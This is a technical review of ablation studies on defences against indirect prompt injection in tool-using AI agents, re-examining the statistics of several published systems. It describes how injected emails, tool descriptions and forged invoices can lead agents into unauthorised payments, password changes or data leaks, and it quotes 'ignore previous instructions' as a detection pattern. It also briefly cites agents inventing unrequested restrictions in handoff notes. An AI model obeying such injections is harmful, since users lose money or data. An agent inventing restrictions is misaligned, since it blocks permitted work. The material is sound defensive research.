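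AgentDojo's developers published logs of several simple defences tested with one agent (the May 2024 version of GPT-4o) and one fixed attack text. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, recomputed the results in November on 76 of the 97 tasks, having set aside the other 21 to develop a separate system. The 95% intervals come from resampling whole tasks.

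| Arm | Attack success (interval) | Benign utility (interval) | Tasks completed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.7% (37.6–53.2) | 67.1% (56.6–77.6) | 51 |
| Spotlighting | 40.2% (32.4–47.1) | 69.7% (59.2–80.3) | 53 |
| Request repeated | 25.4% (18.9–31.4) | 82.9% (73.7–90.8) | 63 |
| Injection detector | 7.9% (4.8–11.4) | 42.1% (31.6–52.6) | 32 |
| Tool filter | 6.5% (4.0–9.3) | 69.7% (59.2–80.3) | 53 |

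Repetition clearly reduced attacks. The evidence that spotlighting did so is weak, because its interval overlaps heavily with the undefended agent's. A paired interval for the difference would be a fairer test, but Shavit doesn't give one.

Repetition also raised benign utility by a net 12 tasks. With one run per task, this gain is statistically significant on an exact McNemar test unless ten or more tasks failed only in the repeated-request arm. Repetition may therefore help the agent keep track of its task as well as resist attacks. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) offers some support from a setting without attackers, where a second copy of an instruction at the end of the prompt raised compliance from 842 to 971 of 1,000 replies but did not improve overall answer accuracy.

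Unlike the two prompt defences, the tool filter restricts which tools the agent receives. Before the agent starts, a model reads the task description and picks the relevant tools. An email cannot make the agent call any of the others, so the filter works like a coarse capability check. In the Acme example, it could remove the tool for forwarding mail, but it would have to leave the payment tool, which is the only tool an attacker needs to get a forged invoice paid.

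The main limit on these figures is that they come from an old model. Shavit also ran GPT-5.2 without any defence on ten of the tasks, with two attacks each. The injected text reached the agent in all 20 runs and the agent never followed it, so a defence had no attack success to reduce. With only 20 runs, the true rate could be as high as 14%, even if the runs were independent. That is still far below 45.7%, so the ranking in the table describes agents that are much easier to attack than GPT-5.2.

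A different attack can also change the result for the same older model. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the descriptions of rarely used tools. The agent reads these descriptions before it calls any tool. Attack success against GPT-4o on AgentDojo stayed relatively high whether the defense was a repeated request, a system-prompt warning or a tool filter. The hidden instructions targeted commonly used tools, such as the one for sending money, which a filter often has to keep.

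### Policy text compared with a trained guard

An operator can also put its policy in a second model, a guard, that reviews each proposed tool call. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared this with putting the policy in the agent's own prompt. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5, and the guard was Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, tested before and after ten rounds of training on newly generated violations and legitimate calls. The main test has 535 legitimate cases and 535 violating ones, in which the agent uses a permitted tool in a forbidden way, for example by transferring more than an allowed amount.

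| Arm | Violations that went through, of 535 | Legitimate requests refused or blocked, of 535 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 527 | 0 |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 79 | 47 |
| Agent without the policy, untrained guard | 105 | 19 |
| Agent without the policy, trained guard | 44 | 40 |

The trained guard beat policy prompting on both counts, and again on 304 cases from other groups of scenarios. But the untrained guard let more violations through than prompting did, so moving the policy to an outside model was not enough to beat prompting. With the same guard prompt, the trained guard stopped 61 more violations than the untrained one and blocked 21 more legitimate requests. The wording of the guard's prompt also mattered. With two other versions of the prompt, the untrained guard let through 86 and 131 violations.

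The test had no arm with both the policy prompt and the guard, so its results don't show whether the guard would catch the 79 violations that a prompted agent still commits, or mostly the ones that prompting already prevents. The first row is also weak evidence of how often agents break rules in ordinary use, because Shang and colleagues built the violating cases from calls that an agent without the policy had already made. They also counted blocked calls rather than completed tasks. An agent that knows the policy can change its action and continue the task, whereas the guard in this test could only allow or block a call.

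### Separating the wording from the architecture

Designers of separated agents usually rewrite the system prompt too. A planner that sees only variable names needs instructions for using them, and an agent whose calls can fail a check needs to know what to do when one fails. Designers often add security advice to these instructions. *SHE* (2026), a safety system with stored rules and a memory of past cases, also instructs its agent in the prompt to treat tool outputs as data and not to retry a blocked action by another route. If the bare agent used for comparison lacks those sentences, their effect will be mistaken for an effect of the architecture. McCauley and colleagues found that a detailed warning alone produced a 58-point improvement with Grok 4.20 and none with Claude Opus 4.6.

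Even one sentence can have a measurable effect. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studied agents that write handoff notes and sometimes invent restrictions in them. It replaced the line "Some actions need approval" with a more exact one and changed nothing else. Across 3,305 matched pairs of notes, an invented restriction appeared only under the old wording in 59 pairs and only under the new wording in nine.

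The simplest remedy is to give every agent the same prompt. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a study of safety constraints that agents forget over long conversations, uses the same short system prompt in every main condition and adds no safety text to the undefended arm. If the architecture needs its own prompt, the experimenter can separate the new text into operating instructions and security advice. Operating instructions, such as how to refer to a variable, make no sense in a bare agent, so they count as part of the component. Security advice can go into either agent.

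Let W stand for the security advice and A for the architecture with its operating instructions. The usual comparison of a full agent with a bare one then splits into two parts:

y(AW) − y(0) = [ y(W) − y(0) ] + [ y(AW) − y(W) ]

The first bracket is the effect of the advice on a bare agent, and the second is what the architecture adds once the advice is there. The usual design lacks only y(W), a bare agent with the same advice. Adding this arm requires another run of the benchmark but no new software. A fourth arm, y(A), shows whether the advice still matters once the architecture is in place. Paraphrases of the advice are also worth testing, since *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) found that rewriting a policy in another style changes how often coding agents comply with it.

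## Quarantined readers: the OpenClaw, AgentSys and AgentSentry tests

A quarantined reader usually changes several things at once, unlike a rule in a prompt. In the Acme example, the deciding model no longer sees the emails, a second model summarises them, the summary may have to fit a fixed format, and the model that reads the emails cannot send any. Some designs also delete suspicious text from tool results. Three ablations from 2026 vary different parts of this combination.

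### The OpenClaw experiment

OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents with many tools. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) used it to split an email assistant into a reader and an actor. The reader sees the emails, and its only tool stores a summary. The actor can fetch the summary and send email, but never sees the original messages. In the full version, the reader writes its summary in JSON, with fields for the sender, subject, body summary and action items. This format is meant to strip out an attack's persuasive wording. A short program also searches each summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but it only logs what it finds, so it blocks no attacks.

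The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Cheng and Tsao reduced its 461,640 submissions to 22,899 distinct attacks that had succeeded in the original challenge. They ran them all against a single OpenClaw agent using GPT-5-mini, and 649 (2.83%) succeeded. They tested the other three arms on only those 649.

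| Successful attacks | Two emails (149) | Ten emails (211) | Ten emails with search (116) | Theft of budget figures (173) | All 649 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 149 | 211 | 116 | 173 | 649 (100%) |
| Structured output alone | 6 | 30 | 7 | 49 | 92 (14.18%) |
| Two agents alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 (0.31%) |
| Two agents with structured output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |

Cheng and Tsao conclude that isolation is the dominant mechanism and that structured output stops the remaining attacks. The four arms appear to test every combination of the two components. Isolation stops 647 attacks when added to the single agent and 92 when added to structured output, so its Shapley value is 56.9 percentage points. Structured output gets the other 43.1 points, even though it stops only two attacks when added to isolation.

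### Selecting attacks that beat the baseline

Those values depend on the single agent's 100%, which is guaranteed because Cheng and Tsao chose the 649 attacks because they had beaten that agent. Some would probably fail on a second try. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) found that an unchanged agent's success rate differed noticeably between two runs of the same attacks.

The possible size of this effect is easy to work out. Let p be an attack's chance of success in one run against the single agent. Attacks with a high p are more likely to enter the selected pool, so the pool's expected success rate in a second run is

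mean(p²) / mean(p), taken over all 22,899 attacks.

A rerun of the single agent on the 649 attacks could be expected to produce anything from about 18 successes (2.83%), if all attacks have the same chance of working, to 649 (100%), if every attack either always works or never works.

Two attacks succeeded against the two-agent arm, far below the bottom of that range, so there is good evidence that splitting the agent reduced successful attacks. Ninety-two succeeded against the structured-output arm, well inside the range. If the single agent also let 92 attacks through on a rerun, the Shapley value of structured output would fall from 43.1 points to 0.2, and isolation's would fall from 56.9 to 14.0. The missing measurement is one more run of the single agent on the same 649 attacks.

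The claim that structured output closes the remaining gap has even weaker support. The two-agent arms differ on two attacks, which only the arm with JSON stopped, so the exact McNemar test gives p = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. Another run of the arm without JSON might have stopped both attacks too.

Cheng and Tsao also scale their results to the full pool of 22,899 attacks, so two successes become 0.009% and 92 become 0.40%. This assumes that the 22,250 attacks that failed against the single agent would also fail against the other arms. But some of them must have failed by luck, and splitting an agent can create new ways to fail. For example, an actor might trust an action item in a summary more than the same words in a stranger's email. If just 0.1% of the 22,250 attacks worked against the two-agent version, they would add 22 successes and raise its rate more than tenfold. Testing a random 3,000 of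 them would be enough to detect a problem of that size, since if none succeeded, the upper limit on their success rate would be about 0.1%.

The actor was also less isolated from injected content than the design suggests. In the full version, the logging program flagged injected content in 63.7% of summaries, or about 413 of 649. The count may include some harmless summaries because the program matches any email address, and the program would miss a paraphrased instruction. Unlike the reader, the actor can send email, so when traces of the attack reached it, safety depended on how its model treated the summary.

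Cheng and Tsao do not report benign utility, but a separate study suggests that isolation can reduce it. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested a quarantined model that summarised tool results for coding agents working on several issues in a shared repository. With no attack present, the share of issues the agents resolved fell by 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.5 to 14.0). None of the three other defences they tested detectably reduced performance on those tasks.

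### AgentSys: workers, a validator and a sanitizer

AgentSys (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, *AGENTSYS*, 2026) gives each tool result to its own short-lived worker agent. Before the main agent fetches Acme's invoice, it lists the fields it wants back, such as an amount and an account number. The worker receives the invoice and this list, but not the user's request, and returns a JSON object. The main agent rejects anything that doesn't parse as JSON. A text field can still carry injected words, but the rest of the email is discarded when the worker ends.

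The idea is that an injection in a normal agent's context can take effect at every later step. In undefended runs with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived with the first tool result and 15.4% when it arrived with the second. That fits the idea, although the early and late injections also belong to different tasks.

Unlike OpenClaw's reader, a worker can call further tools. If it tries to call one with side effects, a validator first decides whether to allow the call. The validator is a language model that sees the user's request, the earlier calls and the proposed call, but no tool results. If it refuses, a sanitizer, also a language model, strips the tool result of text that looks like instructions, and the worker starts again, up to a fixed number of times. The main agent's own calls are not checked.

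Wen and colleagues ran their ablation on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The table names each arm by the components it contains.

| Arm | Attack success | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 30.66% | 63.54% | 48.27% |
| Validator and sanitizer, no isolation | 8.62% | 62.49% | 50.19% |
| Isolation only | 2.19% | 56.10% | 52.61% |
| Isolation and validator | 1.54% | 57.66% | 52.53% |
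| Isolation, with every tool result sanitized | 0.18% | 50.85% | 53.16% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% | 52.87% |

Isolation works almost independently of the validator and sanitizer, and it has a larger effect than the two combined. It divides the attack success rate by 14 when added to the undefended agent and by 11 when added to the validator and sanitizer. Together, the validator and sanitizer divide the rate by 3.6 without isolation and by 2.8 with it. The components seem to overlap heavily when the effects are measured in percentage points, because isolation cuts attack success by 28.5 points when added to the undefended agent but by 7.8 when added to the other two components.

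The undefended figure needs a correction, though, because the undefended agent and full AgentSys apparently faced different versions of the benchmark. In the per-setting results, the undefended agent's Workspace percentages fit 240 attacked runs (43 successes is 17.92%), while full AgentSys's fit 560 (two successes is 0.36%). Wen and colleagues give only overall figures for the other arms. The drop from 8.62% to 0.78% may therefore be a fairer estimate of isolation's effect than the drop from 30.66% to 2.19%, provided that both arms of the first comparison used the larger set.

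Wen and colleagues also credit the main agent's shorter memory for a small gain in benign utility, from 63.54% for the undefended agent to 64.36% for AgentSys. The gain appears only because the average gives the four settings equal weight. The percentages for each setting imply that the undefended agent completed 66 of the 97 tasks and AgentSys completed 64. The isolation-only arm has the same short memory but scored 7.4 points below the undefended agent.

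The sanitizer's effect on utility depends on when it runs. Wen and colleagues label the fifth arm "w/o Validator", but removing the validator also made the sanitizer run on every tool result, so this arm differs from the full system in two ways. Compared with isolation alone, it only adds the sanitizer. Sanitizing every tool result lowered attack success from 2.19% to 0.18%. It also lowered benign utility by 5.3 points, presumably because the sanitizer removed text that the task needed.

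Adding the sanitizer to isolation and the validator, and running it only after a refusal, raised benign utility by 6.7 points. Those runs contained nothing malicious to clean, so the benefit may have come from the retry. An arm that restarts the worker with the original text would test this. Retries cannot explain why full AgentSys also beat isolation alone by 8.3 points, because no validator refused anything in the isolation-only arm. The validator may have caught workers' ordinary mistakes, or the difference may partly be noise, since a single Banking task moves the overall average by 1.6 points.

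The full system resisted attacks that Wen and colleagues designed against it fairly well. Instructing the worker to add an extra field to its JSON raised attack success to 1.43%. Automated refinement of the injected text raised it to 2.06%, and to 6.94% in Banking. They did not run the separate arms against these attacks, so it is unclear whether isolation alone would resist them as well.

The trade-off also looks different with a stronger model. With GPT-5.1, AgentSys reduced attack success from 3.79% to 0.28% but completed 72 of the 97 benign tasks, against 82 for the undefended agent. There is no ablation with that model, so the component responsible for the ten-task drop is unknown.

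### AgentSentry: cleaning compared with blocking

AgentSentry, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues present in *AgentSentry* (2026), keeps a single agent and lets it read tool results directly, so it tests cleaning without a quarantined reader. After each tool result it works as follows:

1. The model proposes its next call, which AgentSentry holds back.
2. AgentSentry replaces the user's request with a fixed question. It asks whether the tool result tries to direct the agent and, if so, for the exact text and the call it demands.
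3. It deletes the quoted text from a copy of the tool result and repeats both steps with the copy.
4. If both the proposed call and the demanded call disappear with the text, it treats the proposed call as the attacker's. It discards the call, and the agent continues the user's task from the cleaned copy.

Two further checks test for influence that builds up over three successive tool results and for a call that matches one demanded in an earlier result. Zhang and colleagues first released the system in February 2026. The ablation in their October revision changes one part of the system at a time, on 560 Workspace runs with Qwen3-Max under one style of attack.

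| Arm | Attack success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full AgentSentry | 0.00% | 92.32% |
| Ends the task at an alarm | 0.00% | 55.36% |
| No deletion of quoted text | 22.50% | 58.21% |
| Fixed question replaced by a paraphrase | 21.07% | 58.93% |
| Fixed question replaced by deleting tool instructions | 19.82% | 60.36% |
| No immediate check (step 4) | 19.64% | 60.71% |
| No check for gradual influence | 1.96% | 89.82% |
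| No check for delayed calls | 1.07% | 91.43% |

The first two rows isolate the benefit of cleaning and continuing, because both versions detect attacks in the same way. The full system completed 517 user tasks and the blocking version 310, so cleaning accounts for the whole gain of 207. Each Workspace task appears in 14 attacked runs, so the gain is spread over at least 15 of the 40 tasks. Cleaning added no measurable security, but it could not have, because no attack succeeded against the blocking version either.

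In the third row, attacks return when AgentSentry stops deleting text because this arm turns off the whole defence. AgentSentry detects attacks by comparing the original tool result with the cleaned copy, so it detects nothing if the two are identical. Detection therefore depends on cleaning, just as a flow check depends on labels, and the result does not contradict the point above.

*AgentVisor* (2026), a defence that also removes the injected task and then continues, shows the same pattern. Its utility under indirect attack fell from 66.67% to 13.33% when it only blocked the attack and did not continue.

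Cleaning is less useful when it runs without a reliable alarm. In another test, Zhang and colleagues cleaned every tool result in which the fixed question turned up a supposed instruction. About as many attacks got through as before, but the system interfered with 21 of 36 harmless runs instead of six. AgentSys also lost utility when its sanitizer ran on everything. Any agent that cleans by default runs the same risk, including DRIFT, a frozen-plan system with its own injection remover.

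Workspace attacks also understate the value of the check for gradual influence. Removing the check raised their success rate by only two points. In a separate set of longer workflows, some attacks made the agent read more than it should and then put the extra material into an email the user had authorised. Without the check, the number of these attacks that succeeded rose from 7 to 43 of 48.

Deleting instructions cannot stop an attack that contains none. Zhang and colleagues designed 36 attacks against AgentSentry's mechanisms, and 19 of these worked on an undefended agent. Two still succeeded with the defence on, both by presenting a false recipient as an ordinary fact, much like the forged Acme invoice. *SPILLWAY* (2026) tries to stop such attacks with a rule that deletes any claim in a tool result that a payee's account has changed, but this rule would also delete a genuine notice from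 Acme that its account had changed. SPILLWAY's cleaner also looks for the wrapper that the benchmark puts around its injections, so a good result on that benchmark is weak evidence about attacks in other forms.

### Which arms are still missing

The case for isolation is the strongest, because it reduced attacks in both the OpenClaw and AgentSys tests by more than the tests' design problems could explain. Rahman and Kim also compared isolation with simply marking the text, using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that held a secret token and read a malicious web page. Attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time when the page was in a separate input role and 21.2% when everything was together, a difference that could be chance. When the agent was split into a planner that never saw the page and a reader that never held the secret, no attacks succeeded in 80 runs. Much of that result follows from the design,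 since a reader cannot reveal a secret it doesn't have.

The evidence is weakest for output format. Of these experiments, only OpenClaw varied it, and its apparent effect there depends on the baseline that nobody reran. AgentSys always returns JSON, so testing format there would require an arm in which workers reply in free text. FIDES could also be used to vary the format, because its isolated query model can be limited to predefined answer types.

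In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) vary the amount of text instead. Their Explore Agent reads untrusted content and passes a short hint to a Safe Agent, which acts without seeing the content. The researchers measure utility and attack success at different limits on the hint's length. This changes how much text can cross the isolation boundary while keeping the isolation constant, which comparing JSON with free text does not guarantee. However, an injection detector also screens every hint, so attributing the results to the length limit requires repeating the test with the detector off.

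The OpenClaw study cannot separate tool removal from context isolation either, because splitting the agent did both. The reader lost the email tool at the same moment that the actor lost sight of the emails. A clean test keeps two agents in every arm and varies these two facts:

| | Actor sees only the summary | Actor also sees the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Reader has no email tool | OpenClaw's two-agent arm | Tool removal only |
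| Reader has the email tool | Context isolation only | Neither |

The most useful addition is the arm in the lower left, which gives the reader its email tool back and changes nothing else. Any extra successful attacks would measure what tool removal contributes once the actor is isolated. The arm in the upper right similarly measures what context isolation contributes. Including both arms also guards against the case where either change alone would stop nearly every attack.

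Results from AgentSys come close to two of these cells. The attack success rate was 2.19% in its isolation-only arm, where workers kept their tools, and 8.34% with a tool filter, which removes tools but leaves everything in one context. The two are not a matched pair, because the filter applies to the whole agent and not just to a reader. A direct test in AgentSys would start from the isolation-only arm and remove the workers' access to tools with side effects. It should also measure benign utility, since some workers may need those tools to finish their part of the task.

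## Frozen plans: the DRIFT and SPA tests

A quarantined reader keeps injected text away from the model that acts. A frozen plan limits what that text can change if it gets through anyway. Two published ablations involve frozen plans. DRIFT adds a plan to an ordinary agent, so its results bear on the plan's effect. SPA has a plan in every arm, so its results cover only the components that Girrens and Wang switched on and off.

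### DRIFT's planner, validator and isolator

In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) put three components around an agent that still reads tool results itself. Their slides follow one request through all three. A user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack, a workplace chat service, and says the details are in a message from Bob in Alice's inbox.

Before the agent opens anything, the planner turns the request into a sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their arguments. Here the sequence is to read Alice's inbox and then invite a user, and the checklist requires the user's name and email address to come from the inbox. The agent still chooses its own calls, but DRIFT compares each one with the plan.

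The validator permits some departures from the plan. Bob's message says that the colleague, Dora, should join two channels and that her contact details are on her website. The plan includes neither opening a website nor adding anyone to a channel. The validator sorts tools into read, write and execute, and it allows any read. For the other two kinds, a model judges whether the new call fits the user's request, and DRIFT updates the plan if it does. Both of the agent's unplanned calls go through.

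After each tool result, a model lists any instructions in it that conflict with the user's request, and the isolator removes them before the result enters the agent's memory. Dora's page, for example, contains both her email address and an injected message telling the agent to do something else first.

Allowing every read is risky because an attacker may only want the agent to open a web page, and a web address can carry private data out. The same slides begin with an attack that tells an agent to visit a phishing site. If the validator treats that visit as a read, as it does when the agent opens Dora's page, only the isolator can stop the attack.

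DRIFT's validator also does nearly the opposite of the one in AgentSys, which refuses calls that a worker could otherwise make. DRIFT's validator allows calls that the plan alone would forbid, so it should raise benign utility and reduce security somewhat.

### The five arms

Li and colleagues tested five arms on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. Their project page still shows results from an earlier run, which revised figures have since replaced.

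| Arm | Attack success, revised | Attack success, earlier | Benign utility, revised | Benign utility, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 30.67% | 30.67% | 63.55% | 63.55% |
| Planner | 2.14% | 1.49% | 43.22% | 37.71% |
| Planner and validator | 5.41% | 3.66% | 58.48% | 59.79% |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 1.35% | 1.29% | 57.29% | 58.48% |
| Isolator alone | 8.96% | 7.95% | 61.49% | 54.85% |

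The planner has the largest effect of any single part, and it also reduces task completion the most. In the revised run, it lowered attack success by 28.5 percentage points, to 2.14%, and benign utility by 20.3 points. Some of the security could come from the agent getting less done. But benign utility fell by about a third, and a similar fall in attack success would have left the rate at about 21%. Most of the reduction must have another cause, most likely that the plan blocked the attackers' calls.

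The planner arm adds a tool sequence and an argument checklist together, so the ablation cannot separate their effects. The sequence stops unplanned calls, while the checklist can stop a planned call with the wrong recipient. An arm with the sequence but no checklist would show how much of the 20-point loss comes from arguments that the planner specified too narrowly.

The validator then recovered 15.3 of the 20.3 points of lost benign utility, while attack success rose by 3.3 points. This trade-off appeared in both runs, as expected from the design.

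As with AgentSys, giving the four settings equal weight understates how much the full system reduces task completion. The equally weighted average falls by 6.3 points from the undefended agent to full DRIFT. But the percentages for each setting correspond to 66 completed tasks out of 97 for the undefended agent and 56 for full DRIFT, a drop of 10.3 points. The two agents completed the same number of tasks in every setting except Workspace, where the count fell from 33 to 23.

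The loss also varies with the model. Full DRIFT completed 70 tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 67 for the undefended agent, and 72 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 77. The ablation covers only GPT-4o-mini, so it is unclear whether a stronger model would lose 20 points with the planner and regain most of them with the validator, or would lose little with the planner.

The two runs also show roughly how much these results can vary. The isolator alone lowered benign utility by 8.7 points in the earlier run and 2.1 in the revised one. Changes to the code or chance could explain the difference. Either way, a difference of a point or two between arms means little. The last two cumulative arms in the revised run differ by 1.2 points, the weight of a single Slack task.

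### The isolator's credit depends on the order

The first four arms in the table are cumulative, adding the planner first, then the validator, then the isolator. The isolator lowers attack success from 5.41% to 1.35%, or 4.1 points, when it is added last. In the isolator-only arm, it lowers the undefended agent's attack success from 30.67% to 8.96%, or 21.7 points, which is about five times as much. In the earlier run, the reduction was 22.7 points with the isolator added first and 2.4 points with it added last.

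Without the isolator-only arm, the planner would appear to account for nearly all of the effect and the isolator for only a small remainder. If the components had been added in the reverse order, the isolator would have appeared to account for most of the effect, with only 7.6 points left for the planner and validator together.

Treating the planner and validator as one component allows a fairer division of credit, because four of the five arms then cover every combination: the undefended agent, the isolator alone, the planner and validator without the isolator, and the full system.

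| Reduction in attack success, in points | Added first | Added last | Average (Shapley value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with validator | 25.3 | 7.6 | 16.4 |
| Isolator | 21.7 | 4.1 | 12.9 |

These figures look like two components that overlap heavily, but as with AgentSys, most of the apparent overlap comes from measuring in percentage points. The isolator divides the attack success rate by 3.4 when it is alone and by 4.0 when the planner and validator are already there. So in both places it removes roughly three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If the pair and the isolator worked independently, the full system would let through

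5.41% × 8.96% / 30.67% = 1.58%,

and the measured rate is 1.35%. The same calculation for the earlier run predicts 0.95%, against a measured 1.29%. One prediction is slightly too high and the other slightly too low, so there is no sign that the isolator mainly catches attacks that the planner would have caught anyway.

One case shows why the plan and the isolator might catch different attacks. A message injected into some hotel reviews changed the agent's final answer to the user, but every tool call and argument was correct, so a plan that governs tool calls had nothing to block. When the isolator removed the message from the reviews, the answer was unaffected.

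The undefended row needs the same correction as the one in the AgentSys ablation. The two rows agree to within a hundredth of a point on every measure, so they almost certainly come from the same runs on the older, smaller set of Workspace attacks. Full DRIFT's Workspace result is consistent with three successes in the newer set of 560 attacks.

The resulting error can be bounded. If the undefended agent's 43 Workspace successes recurred on the larger set, its overall rate would be between 28.1% (if none of the 320 newer attacks worked) and 42.4% (if all of them did). The isolator's credit when added first would then be between 19.1 and 33.4 points, assuming the isolator-only arm faced the larger set. Even the lowest value is more than four times the 4.1 points it gets when added last, so the order effect remains.

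### The missing arm

DRIFT's planner, validator and isolator can each be on or off, but the validator checks for departures from a plan, so it cannot run without the planner. Six of the eight combinations are therefore workable as arms. DRIFT's ablation includes five of them and omits the one with the planner and isolator but no validator.

The missing arm, which is the full system without the validator, should have an attack success rate between 0% and 1.35%. The validator only ever permits more calls, so removing it should not let more attacks through, except by chance. If the isolator removed three quarters of the attacks here too, the rate would be about 0.5%.

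Benign utility is harder to guess. The isolator lowered it by one to nine points in the comparisons above, which suggests a score in the high thirties or low forties. But the validator's 15-point recovery comes from an arm in which the agent still read injected or misleading text, and nobody has measured whether it recovers as much when an isolator is deleting parts of the tool results. Running the missing arm would answer that, and would also show operators with simple tasks whether a strict plan and an isolator are enough without a validator.

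DRIFT's ablation also lacks the matched control for freezing, which is an agent that gets the same plan only as advice. Some of the planner's effect on attacks may come from giving the agent a written list of steps to return to after it reads a distracting email. Comparing the existing arms doesn't separate this effect from the effect of blocking calls.

### Longer tasks

Li and colleagues also compared the strict plan and the version with a validator on tasks of different lengths. The two did about equally well on tasks with one or two tool calls. On tasks with three or more, success with the strict plan dropped sharply, while success with the validator held steady. The validator helped in all four settings, but only slightly in Banking.

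An error in any step can make a strict plan fail, so longer plans will inevitably fail more often. A planner that got each call right 90% of the time would produce a correct two-call plan 81% of the time and a correct three-call plan 73% of the time. That decline is gradual, so a sharp drop at three calls suggests that longer tasks differ in more than length, probably because more of them depend on what the agent finds along the way. Inviting Dora is one such task. The user did not know that her address was on a website, so no planner could have put the website in the plan.

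CaMeL also fails on this request, according to Li and colleagues. Its privileged model writes a program that reads Bob's message and has a quarantined model extract the colleague's name, email address and channels. The address is not in the message. The quarantined model has no tools, so it cannot open the website, and the program has no step that opens it.

In the extreme case, the user's request gives almost no detail about the task. For example, one AgentDojo user asks the agent to complete the week's to-dos listed in a colleague's email. On six such open-ended tasks, the undefended agent's completion rate was 25.7%, DRIFT's was 17.8% and CaMeL's was zero. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but CaMeL's zero follows from its design. These tasks are also the hardest to defend, because the user has told the agent to follow instructions in an email, and an injected instruction looks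 like another to-do.

Length and data dependence are therefore confounded in AgentDojo. Separating their effects would require long tasks whose steps are all predictable, such as sending the same notice to six named people, and short tasks whose second call depends on the result of the first. If the strict plan failed only on the data-dependent tasks, the only remedy would be some form of replanning, not a better initial plan.

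### SPA: one planning call and a check before anything runs

SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, takes the frozen plan further than DRIFT does. A model writes the whole plan in one call and never reads a tool result. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and cannot add, drop or reorder steps.

The plan is a JSON list with six kinds of step: call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, fetch a stored result, branch on a condition, and loop over a list. Each value in the plan must be a constant, a reference to an earlier result, or a structure built from those. The language has no arithmetic or text templates. Each query to the quarantined model must declare the form of its answer, and the software rejects any answer that doesn't match. These restrictions make it possible to trace from the plan alone which results will feed into which calls.

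For the Acme invoice, the plan could look like this:

1. Call the mail tool to fetch Acme's message.
2. Query the quarantined model for the amount and the account number.
3. Call the payment tool with both values.
4. Show the user a confirmation.

SPA checks this plan before fetching anything. If the payment tool requires trusted arguments, step 3 breaks the rule because both values come from an email, so SPA rejects the whole plan. The user gets no payment, and no summary even if the plan included one. An agent that checked each call as it came up could have finished the harmless steps.

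Checking early also forces SPA to be cautious about branches. Suppose the user supplies Acme's account number and asks the agent to pay only if the email says that the bill is overdue. All the arguments are now trusted, but the decision to pay depends on an untrusted email, so SPA rejects this plan as well. (Text for display gets milder treatment. SPA blanks out an item that the user may not see and shows the rest.)

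If the plan is malformed, fails the check or hits a tool error, the request ends without a retry. Girrens and Wang chose this because an attacker could use feedback to the planner as a channel, and because a planner that can keep revising might eventually find an unsafe plan that the check accepts. As a result, ordinary mistakes also end the request.

### Real and abstract tools, with and without flow control

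The SPA ablation varies the flow check just described and how the planner learns about tools. Normally the planner gets the names and descriptions of the installed tools, but an attacker may have written those, as in the attack that Shi and colleagues tested. In abstract mode, a model reads only the user's request and invents descriptions of the tools the request seems to need. The planner writes its plan using these invented tools, and another model then tries to match each one to an installed tool and writes code to convert between the two. If any tool in the plan has no match, the request fails.

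All four arms used GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 949 attacked runs.

| Arm | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | Runs that reached execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tools, no flow check | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% | about 81% |
| Real tools, flow check | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% | about 37% |
| Abstract tools, no flow check | 14.1% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 9–12% |
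| Abstract tools, flow check | 6.7% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 9–12% |

With real tools, the flow check reduced benign utility by 24 percentage points. This figure weights each setting by its number of attacked runs, so Workspace dominates it. Counting each task once gives 51 completed tasks without the check and 27 with it. Of the 24 lost tasks, ten were in Workspace, seven in Travel, six in Slack and one in Banking.

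Banking lost least, which is odd because its tasks often involve payments based on outside documents. A defect in the scoring may explain this. Girrens and Wang found that five of the 16 Banking tasks count as completed even if the agent does nothing, because the starting state already passes the completion check. A flow check can therefore reject the plan for one of those tasks without lowering the score.

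The security benefit is small because only four attacks succeeded with real tools and no flow check. None succeeded with the check. All four were on the same Banking task, and even if they were independent, the exact McNemar test would give p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The way the attacks worked is better evidence for the flow check. The quarantined model read injected text and passed the attacker's values to tools that should accept only trusted values. The check forbids this whatever the model does.

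Three of the four attacks made unauthorised transfers, and the fourth changed the user's password. Since SPA cannot add a step during execution, the step that changed the password must have been in the plan before the agent read anything. This Banking task is one of the six open-ended tasks from the DRIFT test. A frozen plan protects less when the request is vague, because a planner that does not know what an outside document will ask for may include steps for many possibilities, and an attacker can then trigger one of them.

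### Why the flow check looks cheaper with abstract tools

The flow check caused a drop of 24.0 points with real tools and 7.4 with abstract ones. Taken at face value, the difference is an interaction of more than 16 points between the two components. It might suggest that abstract planning produces plans that satisfy the flow rules more easily.

The records of where runs stopped suggest a more ordinary explanation, that most abstract runs failed before the flow check could reject them. Girrens and Wang draw the same conclusion. About 75% of abstract runs failed because a tool found no match. Matching happens before the flow check, so the check could affect no more than the remaining quarter. Runs with real tools had no matching stage, and the check stopped about 53% of them.

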